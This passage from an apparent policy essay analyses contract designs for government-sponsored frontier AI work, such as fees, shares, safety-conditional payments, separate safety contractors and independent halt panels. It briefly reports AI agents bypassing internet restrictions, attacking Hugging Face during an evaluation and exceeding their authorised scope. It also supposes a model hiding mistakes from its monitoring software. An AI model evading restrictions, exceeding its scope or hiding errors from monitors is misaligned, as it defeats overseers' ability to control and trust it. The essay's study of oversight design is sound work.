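The figures for OpenAI are less certain. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed people who put annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November. The company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it was close to $50 billion at the end of September. Axios, also relying on unnamed sources, had reported nearly $70 billion that month in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). Different definitions may explain some of the gap, since OpenAI's measure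 adds a yearly projection of recent usage to its subscription income. At $50 billion, the Pentagon's ceiling is 0.4 per cent of a year's revenue.

OpenAI's largest publicly recorded federal payment in early 2026 was $3.5m, under a contract to train staff at US Cyber Command, according to Poulson in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. That payment and the Pentagon's $2m together equal about an hour of OpenAI's revenue, though classified work may pay more.

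Total revenue exaggerates the objection, though, because a laboratory that considers two more months of testing risks only the income that the delay would cost it. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 10 per cent. At the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, a two-month delay would give up about $1.1 billion of revenue. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent for that quarter, which would make the lost profit about $125m. (On the unadjusted figures, Anthropic made an operating loss.)

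That is nearly twice the $70m fee in the earlier examples. But a contract bonus of $2m for each day saved would add another $120m over the same two months, so choosing a flat fee would remove about half of the laboratory's total reason to hurry. Choosing a flat fee matters much less if the laboratory would also permanently lose customers to a rival because of the delay, or if the contract is as small as the 2025 agreements.

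### Shares and stock-market listings

Staff at a frontier laboratory have a more direct interest in its commercial success than its annual profit suggests. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it had promised but not yet issued. A 1 per cent change in that value is $15 billion, or 75 times the Pentagon's contract ceiling.

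Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that each of the seven founders planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the offering, worth about $280m at the final price. The founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 per cent of their shares eventually. Other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, while most of the remaining shares stay locked up for up to 180 days.

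In Andersson's theory, a flat fee affects the test team through its managers, but shares affect its engineers directly. An engineer who holds $5m in shares gains $500,000 when the share price rises by 10 per cent, whatever the sponsor pays the company.

A public scandal would lower the share price, so owning shares gives staff some reason to be careful as well as to hurry. The lock-up strengthens the reason to be careful for a few months, when they cannot sell. But shareholders, like reactor owners, have limited liability, so the share price cannot reflect the full harm of a disaster.

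Outside shareholders have little direct power at Anthropic. The founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote, and a separate trust, set up to protect the company's public mission, elects four of the seven directors. The founders and employees also own shares, and together they can overrule the trust, according to Thezvi's reading of the prospectus.

The company's financial commitments may constrain it more than its investors' votes do. The Tech Portal reports about $895 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. That $69.8 billion is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. With bills this large, the company needs its sales to keep growing, so a long pause would be expensive even if every shareholder approved it.

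OpenAI has not yet gone public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more it had hoped for in September. Its November revenue was nearly 20 per cent below its internal forecast, a gap of roughly $12 billion a year. Managers preparing to go public under those conditions have a strong reason to release a popular model soon.

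### The next government contract

Later public work can also matter more to a contractor than its current fee. F. M. Scherer, Peck's co-author on the 1962 weapons study, argued in a 1964 sequel that American weapons firms often cared more about follow-on business than about profit on the current contract. This helps explain why sharing ratios had so little visible effect.

Suppose a laboratory could save $50m by releasing a team, and a sharing ratio of 0.5 would let it keep $25m of that. Keeping the team would raise its chance of winning a $2 billion follow-on contract by 10 percentage points. At a profit margin of 13 per cent, that increase is worth $26m, so the laboratory keeps the team despite the contract's cost incentive. The follow-on contract would protect a safety team only if the sponsor valued safety when choosing the winner.

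The Genesis Mission is an AI research programme run by the US Department of Energy. Companies contribute to it in the hope of later revenue, according to an interview with Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026). Google's public-sector arm, for example, promised researchers $40m of cloud credits and AI usage.

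In the payment formula, a free contribution is a negative fee with no power. Yet a company that gives away $40m to win later business has a strong reason to impress the people who will award it. This is one executive's account, and the programme applies AI to science rather than paying laboratories to build frontier models. A sponsor can still learn from it that a contractor may have strong incentives even when its fee is small or negative.

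### The dropped pledge and the pauses

The market can reward safety as well as capability. Companies that let an AI agent handle their payments want one that stays within its instructions, and they may pay more for it. In the attention example with k = 0.1, where staff only mildly dislike lopsided work, an outside reward of 2 for capability left just 0.5 units of safety effort. If customers also paid 1 for each unit of safety work, safety effort would rise to 3.25 units under the same flat fee. The damage comes from the difference between the two rewards, so how far commercial revenue crowds out safety depends on how much more customers pay for capability.

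Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 suggests that commercial revenue can outweigh anything in the contract. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, had promised to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready, but the version of 24 February dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a laboratory with a small lead takes fewer precautions for the same reason.

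Commercial rivalry is the obvious explanation, but political pressure may have contributed, since the dispute with the Pentagon reached a crisis that same week. Anthropic may also have believed that stopping alone would achieve little, which Gan's simulation supports. A company that gives up a promise to pause may still pause, so the change is evidence about its commitments more than about its testing.

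Events later in the year point the other way. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its models for release, and delayed its largest planned such run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it paused further training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

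OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters article citing The Wall Street Journal, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

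Both companies were preparing to sell shares when they made these decisions, so commercial incentives do not always outweigh other concerns, at least when the problem is serious and recent. But the pauses may have served the companies' commercial interests too. OpenAI had just been publicly embarrassed, and few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. By the end of November OpenAI had released another model, GPT-6.2. People close to the company blamed the model's poor reception for disappointing sales.

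Both sets of events fit Laffont and Tirole's account of repeat business. The pauses dealt with faults that show up in use, such as agents breaking into other people's systems, while the pledge that Anthropic dropped dealt with rarer dangers, which have not yet given any customer a reason to switch suppliers. But two companies in one year are not enough to establish that pattern, and neither was working under a flat-fee development contract. A better test would be whether each company cut its models' planned testing time by more when sales were weak.

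Statements of intent add little evidence about whether commercial revenue outweighs the contract. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Thezvi reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

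### Why weak pay calls for limits on other work

If outside rewards distort a laboratory's work, the sponsor can restrict the activities that produce them, as Holmström and Milgrom suggest. In their model, the employer can ban an outside activity but cannot limit the amount, much as an office can forbid private phone calls more easily than ration them. A worker with a good bonus spends little time on private business because each hour costs them bonus pay, while a worker on a flat wage has no such reason to stop.

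Suppose a laboratory earns 6t − ½t² by giving t units of attention to a commercial product, and each unit it gives to the sponsor's project instead is worth 4 to the sponsor. If the sponsor pays a bonus of a for each unit given to its project, the laboratory gives 6 − a units to the commercial product.

| Bonus for the sponsor's work | Attention to commercial product | Worth to laboratory | Worth on sponsor's project | Better policy |
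|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 18 | 24 | Ban |
| 1 | 5 | 17.5 | 20 | Ban |
| 3 | 3 | 13.5 | 12 | Allow |

The laboratory's first hours of attention to its commercial product are worth more than the same hours spent on the sponsor's project. Banning commercial work still makes sense under a flat fee, because the laboratory would keep giving the product more attention until another hour was worth nothing. The harder the sponsor's work is to measure, the smaller the best bonus and the more outside activities the sponsor should exclude. Holmström and Milgrom think this may explain why bureaucracies combine flat pay with rigid rules. A sponsor that paid a flat fee but left its laboratory free to sell would be adopting the flat pay without the rules.

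The model treats the sponsor's project as a single task, so a ban on outside business brings more attention to the project, but the model doesn't determine how much of that attention goes to safety. It also assumes that outside business benefits only the contractor, but commercial sales also help the sponsor by bringing in money for chips and exposing faults that a small group of government users might never find.

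### What an exclusive contract would need

A sponsor could not realistically make all of Anthropic or OpenAI work for it alone, because it would have to compensate investors for a business worth more than a trillion dollars. It could instead ask for a separate unit with its own staff, chips and accounts. This would also make it harder for the company to shift overheads onto the sponsor, as Rogerson described.

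The unit's discoveries would still be valuable to its parent company. The sponsor could own the finished model and forbid commercial versions, or allow them only after a delay. If a year's delay halved the model's commercial value, it would also halve the laboratory's outside reward. In the earlier example, halving that reward greatly increased safety effort. Either rule would be hard to enforce, because researchers remember which methods worked and can describe them to colleagues in a few minutes.

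Pay would have to change as well. Staff who moved to the unit would need to sell their shares or hand them to a trustee who would invest the money elsewhere. Anthropic's lock-up would prevent many of them from selling until May 2027. The sponsor would then have to replace the shares with cash. If 500 researchers each expected to gain $2m a year from their shares, replacing those gains would cost $1 billion a year, as much as the whole project in the earlier examples.

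Ordinary US cost rules make this harder. They do not reimburse pay tied to a company's share price, which suits a low-powered contract, but they also cap the pay a contractor can charge for each employee at well under $1m a year. Agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers, and an agency sponsoring frontier AI would need to make them often.

### The weapons laboratories

The United States has had exclusive laboratories of this kind since the 1940s in its nuclear weapons laboratories, which the government owns and contractors operate. The University of California ran Los Alamos from 1943 to 2006 for a modest fee. AT&T managed Sandia through a subsidiary from 1949 to 1993 for no profit, and DuPont had earlier run Hanford for a fee of one dollar. Researchers had no shares in the laboratories, and no private customer could buy the main product.

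Even AT&T had interests outside the contract. The Justice Department sued the company in 1949 to separate it from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm, whose subsidiary ran Sandia. AT&T cited its defence work in arguing against a break-up, and in 1956 it settled the case and kept Western Electric. For decades, the settlement restricted AT&T mainly to regulated communications and government work, the kind of limit on commercial spin-offs that an AI sponsor might want.

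Removing commercial rewards made it easier to stop work, at least once. In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos halted almost all work there after a laser injured an intern's eye and two classified disks seemed to be missing. Some work did not resume for months, and investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed. The government bore the cost, officially estimated at between about $120m and $370m, and the laboratory had no customers to lose to a rival.

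The injury also shows that a laboratory with few outside rewards can still be careless. In 2006 the government gave the contract to a consortium that included private companies, and raised the maximum annual fee from under $10m to more than $70m. The consortium also had serious safety problems, and in 2013 it paused work at the plutonium plant because its precautions against an accidental chain reaction were weak. So the record does not clearly favour either arrangement.

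Applying this precedent to AI is an inference, and the labour markets differ greatly. An AI researcher who leaves a project can do the same work at a start-up, which a bomb designer leaving Los Alamos could not. The people most willing to leave might also be those the sponsor most wanted to keep. Some researchers would accept less money to work on a public project with time for careful testing, as Besley and Ghatak's theory predicts, but others would see no reason to give up their shares.

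The sponsor would also lose access to private capital. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion in its listing and a private share sale alongside it, and customers pay for much of its computing. An exclusive unit would depend on annual public budgets for its chips. Separating the staff, computers and accounts would also take time. If it took six months, a sponsor with a three-month lead could lose that lead before the unit trained its first model.

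Outside revenue also gives a laboratory some protection from its sponsor. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, it risked very little of its income. Poulson cites a Financial Times report that the company's projected annual revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in early March, during the dispute. An exclusive contractor that refused an order to cut its testing short would be defying its only customer. Exclusivity would therefore weaken the market's pressure for speed but make the sponsor's pressure harder to resist.

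## Contracts between the extremes: award fees, safety conditions and separate safety contracts

Besides paying a flat fee or strongly rewarding speed or savings, a sponsor can have officials grade the contractor's work, take back part of the fee after a safety failure, hire a second firm to do the safety work, or send in inspectors who can halt a project. Supporters argue that a flat fee removes a bad incentive without adding a good one. But each design works only if someone notices problems and acts on them, and a sponsor in a hurry may fail to do either.

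### Award fees

Under an award-fee contract, a board of officials grades the contractor about every six months against a plan, and a more senior official, usually from outside the programme, decides the payment. The officials have to see enough of the work to judge it, but they don't have to prove anything in court. In principle, this kind of contract suits safety effort that a sponsor can see but not prove.

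GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) examined what the Pentagon got for this money. Its estimates cover the 597 larger contracts that offered award or incentive fees between fiscal years 1999 and 2003, and are based on a random sample of 93. The median award-fee contract had paid out 90 per cent of the available fee. Contractors had collected about $8 billion in award fees, regardless of how their programmes turned out, and earned at least some of the fee in 99 per cent of evaluation periods.

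When officials did withhold money, they often offered it again later, a practice called rollover. About half of the award-fee contracts used it, and the fees rolled over totalled $669 million. The Joint Strike Fighter programme rolled over everything its contractors failed to earn, so they could still collect the maximum even though development costs had risen by $10.1 billion. The main contractor on a missile-warning satellite system received 74 per cent of the available award fee even though development costs had nearly doubled.

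The grading criteria were partly to blame. On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half of the award fee, or $28m, depended on matters such as how responsive the managers were and whether paperwork arrived on time. Officials believed that fees had improved performance on 77 per cent of award-fee and incentive-fee contracts, but the Pentagon had no data to check this.

GAO thought the fees failed to motivate contractors. A supporter of low-powered contracts might be less troubled, because a fee that pays 90 per cent almost regardless of results is close to a flat fee. The rest of the fee still depends on what officials value. With a $70m pool, a laboratory whose award fell from 93 per cent, the median for a single period, to 70 per cent would lose $16m. If officials mainly wanted an early model, that $16m would depend on speed.

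GAO praised the Airborne Laser, an aircraft-mounted weapon for shooting down missiles, as an exception. Its contractor had earned 95 per cent of the available fee despite delays and rising costs. In June 2002 officials made the next $73.6m depend on a successful demonstration by December 2004. The contractor missed the goal and received none of it. For frontier AI, this fix could do more harm than the problem it addresses, because it turns an award fee into a large milestone payment for capability. GAO also found a missile programme that could recover fees it had already paid if deficiencies came to light later. That practice would transfer better, because deficiencies in an AI model often would come to light later.

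The government tightened its rules after the review. GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately* reports that the White House procurement office issued guidance for all agencies, and that Congress cut one year's Joint Strike Fighter budget by almost $65m because of rolled-over fees. GAO later found that practice still varied. The agency in charge of nuclear weapons allowed no payment for unsatisfactory work, while the Energy Department's Office of Science had not defined the terms in its scoring system. In 2009 federal regulators banned rollover and limited contractors rated merely satisfactory to half of the fee pool.

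These rules stop officials from later paying a fee they first denied, but they don't prevent generous grading. A hurried sponsor could give delivery most of the weight in the plan, or a senior official could raise the board's rating, as one did at Rocky Flats in 1991.

### Making the whole fee depend on safety

The Energy Department can also take away some or all of the fee a contractor has earned, under whatever formula the contract uses, after a safety or security failure. A notice in the Federal Register (1999) introduced the clause that allows this as a way to keep other performance goals from compromising safety. The current version, *970.5215-3 Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024), applies to contractors that run the department's sites and sorts failures into three degrees. The last column shows what each would cost on a $70m annual fee.

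| Degree | Example | Share of fee lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A failure that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure a worker | 26–100% | $18.2m–$70m |
| Second | Not following the approved safety system | 11–26% | $7.7m–$18.2m |
| Third | Not correcting problems that inspectors have documented | Up to 11% | Up to $7.7m |

The clause covers fixed fees as well as incentive fees, so a contract can be low-powered on cost and speed but high-powered on safety failures. Officials only need to show that the contractor broke a safety requirement, without measuring effort or waiting for a disaster. Somebody must have written that requirement first, which is easier to do for radiation protection than for a new kind of AI model.

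Officials must consider mitigating factors, including whether the contractor reported the failure itself. A small reduction in the penalty may not make reporting worthwhile. Suppose a laboratory discovers a first-degree failure that would cost it 40 per cent of its fee, or $28m, and outsiders have a 20 per cent chance of finding out if it keeps quiet. Failing to notify the department of a safety event is only a third-degree failure, so hiding it adds at most $7.7m to the penalty if it is discovered. The expected cost of hiding it is then about $7.1m, so the laboratory gains by reporting only if officials cut the $28m by about three-quarters or more.

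The clause is stricter about secrets, since a contractor that doesn't promptly report the loss of top-secret information commits a first-degree failure and can lose its entire fee. If concealing a safety failure carried the same maximum penalty, hiding it would cost the laboratory $14m on average, and officials would only need to halve the $28m for laboratories that report failures to make reporting worthwhile. An AI sponsor would do better to apply the security rule to safety failures.

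The government can also cut a contractor's fee over old failures once it learns of them. Weapons Complex Monitor reports that the Energy Department took $2.6m from a potential $6.7m fee at a former uranium plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, where failings in radiation protection dated from 2011 to 2019. But the total cut for an evaluation period can't exceed the fee earned in that period, so even the largest cut would be tiny compared with the harm from an AI disaster.

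Under FindLaw's *970.1504–1–2 Fee policy*, the contracting officer needs a senior programme official's agreement before cutting a fee, and also before deciding that a failure deserves no cut. The second requirement prevents a junior officer from quietly excusing a failure. However, the senior official is also responsible for the programme's progress, and could easily find enough mitigating factors to spare a contractor whose work the sponsor needed quickly.

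### The clean-up of Rocky Flats

The Energy Department combined safety conditions with a strong incentive when it cleaned up Rocky Flats after weapons production ended. In 2000 it gave the contractor Kaiser-Hill a new contract to demolish the plant and remove the waste. Dan and Sandlin (2001) describe the terms in *The Rocky Flats Closure Contract*. One was contracts director at the department's site office and the other at Kaiser-Hill.

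The contract set a target cost of $3.963 billion and a target fee of $340m. Kaiser-Hill would keep 30 cents of every dollar it saved and lose 30 cents of every dollar of overrun beyond the first $200m, a sharing ratio of 0.3. These adjustments could raise the fee to $460m or lower it to $150m. The company could also earn up to $20m for finishing early or lose up to $20m for finishing late.

The standard safety clause cut the fee for an evaluation period, but this contract had no evaluation periods, so the two sides negotiated their own penalties. The worst events, such as a death the contractor caused, could cost it six months of fee. Conditions significantly adverse to safety could cost up to $2m, and signs of inattention up to $250,000.

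Some of these penalties were small next to the cost incentive. At a sharing ratio of 0.3, a saving of $6.7m earned Kaiser-Hill $2m, which was the maximum penalty in the middle category. If neglecting a precaution saved more than $6.7m, the company would come out ahead even after paying that penalty. Six months of the target fee was about $25m, equal to the company's share of roughly $80m in savings.

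The results were still good. Kaiser-Hill declared the work complete on 13 October 2005, 14 months ahead of the target date. According to GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup of Rocky Flats* (2006), the contract cost just over $4.1 billion, including a $510m fee. The Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats Closure Legacy* (2006) reports a saving of $530m against the contract budget and records no deaths or serious injuries.

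| Cases per 100 full-time workers | July 1995 | End of 2004 | Contract limit | Construction industry, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable injuries | 7.6 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Cases with lost workdays | 4.6 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Kaiser-Hill had run the site since 1995, so part of the improvement may have come before the new contract. But on these figures, a contractor with a strong reason to save time and money also kept its workers unusually safe. GAO (2005) suggests this was partly because a single significant safety infraction could shut down work. Safety therefore protected Kaiser-Hill's profit, as it did for the reactor owners in Hausman's study. Extra testing, by contrast, usually delays an AI model.

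The record on nuclear safety was less reassuring. After a run of incidents, the site office asked early in 2001 for a special safety review, which the Department of Energy carried out in February and March. That July, the department's *Preliminary Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2001) proposed a $385,000 fine for nuclear safety failures. Its *Preliminary Notice of Violation and Proposed Civil Penalty* (2004) proposed another $522,500 over incidents in 2003 that included a fire in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium. Together the fines came to less than 0.2 per cent of the contractor's fee. Injury rates count stitches and lost workdays, so they are a poor guide to the chance of a rare nuclear accident. A sponsor that judged an AI laboratory by its count of minor incidents could similarly misjudge the risk of a rare, serious one.

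The incentive was also expensive. A government estimate recommended a target fee of no more than 5 per cent of the contract's cost, but the parties settled on 9 per cent without competition. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Issues Regarding Fee Structure for Three Environmental Management Contracts* (2001) put the difference at $157m and criticised the department for not properly documenting its reasons. The department replied that its records were sufficient.

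In 2003, when Kaiser-Hill was confident of earning the maximum fee and had stopped pushing for further savings, the department raised the maximum by $100m. The company earned $49m of this for saving another $129m. A sponsor in a hurry could likewise raise the maximum fee to reward speed. Any safety penalties set in dollars would then be smaller relative to the fee the contractor could earn.

Applying this case to AI is an inference, and I don't think clean-up is a fair model for inventing a new technology. Dan and Sandlin list seven physical conditions that defined completion, such as demolishing the buildings and covering their foundations with at least three feet of fill. Nobody could write such a list for a frontier model. Federal and state regulators had staff on the site continuously and could demand changes as the work went on. Kaiser-Hill also had no product to sell elsewhere. The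 dry climate and plutonium's low solubility in water also helped.

The workers did invent new methods, such as wiping contaminated equipment with a chemical that made it safe enough to ship whole, but their goal was fixed. Building a secure data centre for an AI project would be a closer match than developing a model. The site's previous contract is a better warning for model development. It tied pay to performance measures that the parties negotiated every year, and Dan and Sandlin say these worked almost too well, because they led to behaviour at odds with the project's long-term needs.

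### Hiring someone else for the safety work

Holmström and Milgrom recommend giving the tasks a sponsor can easily measure to one contractor under strong incentives, and the poorly measured tasks to another under weak incentives. The sponsor can then reward measurable work without drawing attention away from the rest.

In the earlier example, a contractor had ten units of attention and gained 2 privately from each unit of capability work. Suppose a sponsor hires two such contractors, whose staff don't mind lopsided work. If each does both jobs, each puts 12 units into capability and none into safety, so the result is worthless. If one does all the capability work and the other all the safety work, the sponsor gets 12 units of capability and 10 of safety, worth about 11. Separating the jobs therefore protects safety from outside rewards, which a flat fee alone can't do. But the safety contractor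 must work willingly without a bonus, and the sponsor must be able to keep it out of capability work.

Some safety work is easy to give to an outside firm, such as attacking a finished model, monitoring its use or repeating the laboratory's tests. Work that serves both safety and sales, such as training a model to follow instructions, is harder to separate. If the laboratory did only the capability part, the outside firm would have to repair a model it had not designed. It would also need access to the weights, the training data and the people who understood them, all of which the laboratory controls.

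A sponsor could pay outside testers for each serious fault they find, since a fault is often easy to verify once found. But the testers might then concentrate on common faults and neglect rare ones that could take months to find, so a flat fee for a stated amount of searching is probably safer for the open-ended part of the testing.

A separate safety contractor needs the right to finish its work as well as the money to do it, because a hurried sponsor could otherwise defeat the arrangement by releasing the model early. Similarly, at Rocky Flats, the Energy Department planned an independent check of Kaiser-Hill's scans for remaining radiation but never completed it. Officials told GAO that the check would not have added enough information, but they had no document recording the decision not to complete it.

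### Inspectors, auditors and safety cases

Inspection can replace some incentives. If an outside inspector can refuse permission for the next step, the sponsor doesn't have to make caution profitable. The inspector still has to recognise danger, and the laboratory must give them the access they need to look for it.

AI companies made several promises of this kind in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, and Anthropic committed to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These commitments are voluntary, and either company could drop its own, as Anthropic did in February with its promise to pause.

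On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. He promised to appoint someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton answers to the president, so he could do little to protect a contractor from a president who wanted speed.

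OpenAI also proposed in September that safety cases should precede frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Nobody can test the finished model before training, so the argument would have to rest on evidence from smaller models, the security of the computers and the conditions for stopping training. Starting that early makes sense, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. But the proposal is not binding. When OpenAI paused training later that month, it said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left the decision with the company.

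A contract could make all three commitments enforceable. For example, the sponsor could repay the computing costs of a training run only if an independent body had accepted the safety case before the run began. If the run cost $216m, as in the earlier example, a laboratory that started without approval would risk losing that sum, about three times a $70m fee. The contract could also guarantee evaluators' access and pay them a flat fee for a fixed term, so that their findings would not affect their income.

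The sponsor could still choose a friendly auditor, keep awkward questions out of the audit or waive the requirement. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can already waive requirements that aren't in a statute, so inspection terms would be better protected in a statute than in a contract alone.

### An illustrative contract for one training programme

The following contract is an illustration that no government or laboratory has proposed, and its figures come from the earlier invented examples. It covers a two-year programme with a budget of $1,000m.

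| Term | Provision |
|---|---|
| Fee | The sponsor pays $70m in equal quarterly instalments, including during a halt |
| Costs | The sponsor repays all allowable costs and sets aside $150m of the budget for safety work |
| Capability bonus | The laboratory can earn at most $7m, after approval for release, and nothing for speed |
| Stop right | An independent panel can halt training or release for up to 60 days and can renew the halt |

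Equal repayment removes the profit from mislabelling costs. The laboratory can't spend the $150m on capability work, and any unspent money goes back to the sponsor. A laboratory that ran short of capability funds might still mislabel some work, so auditors would need to check the larger charges.

The bonus is the most doubtful term, and a cautious sponsor would set it at zero, in line with the basic attention model. If the laboratory insists on some reward for results, capping the bonus at $7m limits the damage. To satisfy the US rules on incentive contracts, the parties could add a ceiling on total spending.

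Now suppose that, near the end of training, the laboratory's staff find that the model sometimes hides mistakes from the software that monitors it. The panel orders a 60-day halt, and the staff run another $50m of tests. Keeping 50,000 chips idle for 60 days at $2 an hour each costs $144m, so the sponsor's bill rises by $194m. The halt is worth it if it lowers the chance of a $100bn accident by at least about 0.2 percentage points.

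The laboratory's fee doesn't change, but any bonus arrives 60 days late. Under a firm fixed price with a bonus of $2m for each day saved, the same halt would cost the laboratory $194m in extra spending and $120m in lost bonuses. That $314m loss would give its managers a reason to argue that the hidden mistakes were harmless.

Delays would still cost the laboratory commercial profit. In the earlier example based on Anthropic's figures, a two-month delay cost about $125m, far more than the bonus. The panel can order a halt regardless of such losses, but the laboratory might hide the problem from the panel. Even the threat of losing the whole fee, an expected penalty of $14m in the example above, would not be enough to deter concealment. The panel would therefore need its own technical staff inside the laboratory, with direct access to the test results.

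US contracting officers can order many contractors to stop work for up to 90 days. This contract gives that power to people the sponsor can't command. A legislature could appoint them for fixed terms and fund them separately, or the partner governments in a joint project could each choose one of them. This would write Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board into the contract.

A determined sponsor could leave seats on the panel empty or withhold classified information from its members. It could also move the next training run to a new agreement that didn't mention the panel, perhaps using the flexible "other transaction" form the Pentagon chose in 2025. To prevent such a move, the panel's authority would have to cover every frontier model the sponsor paid the laboratory to train, under any agreement.
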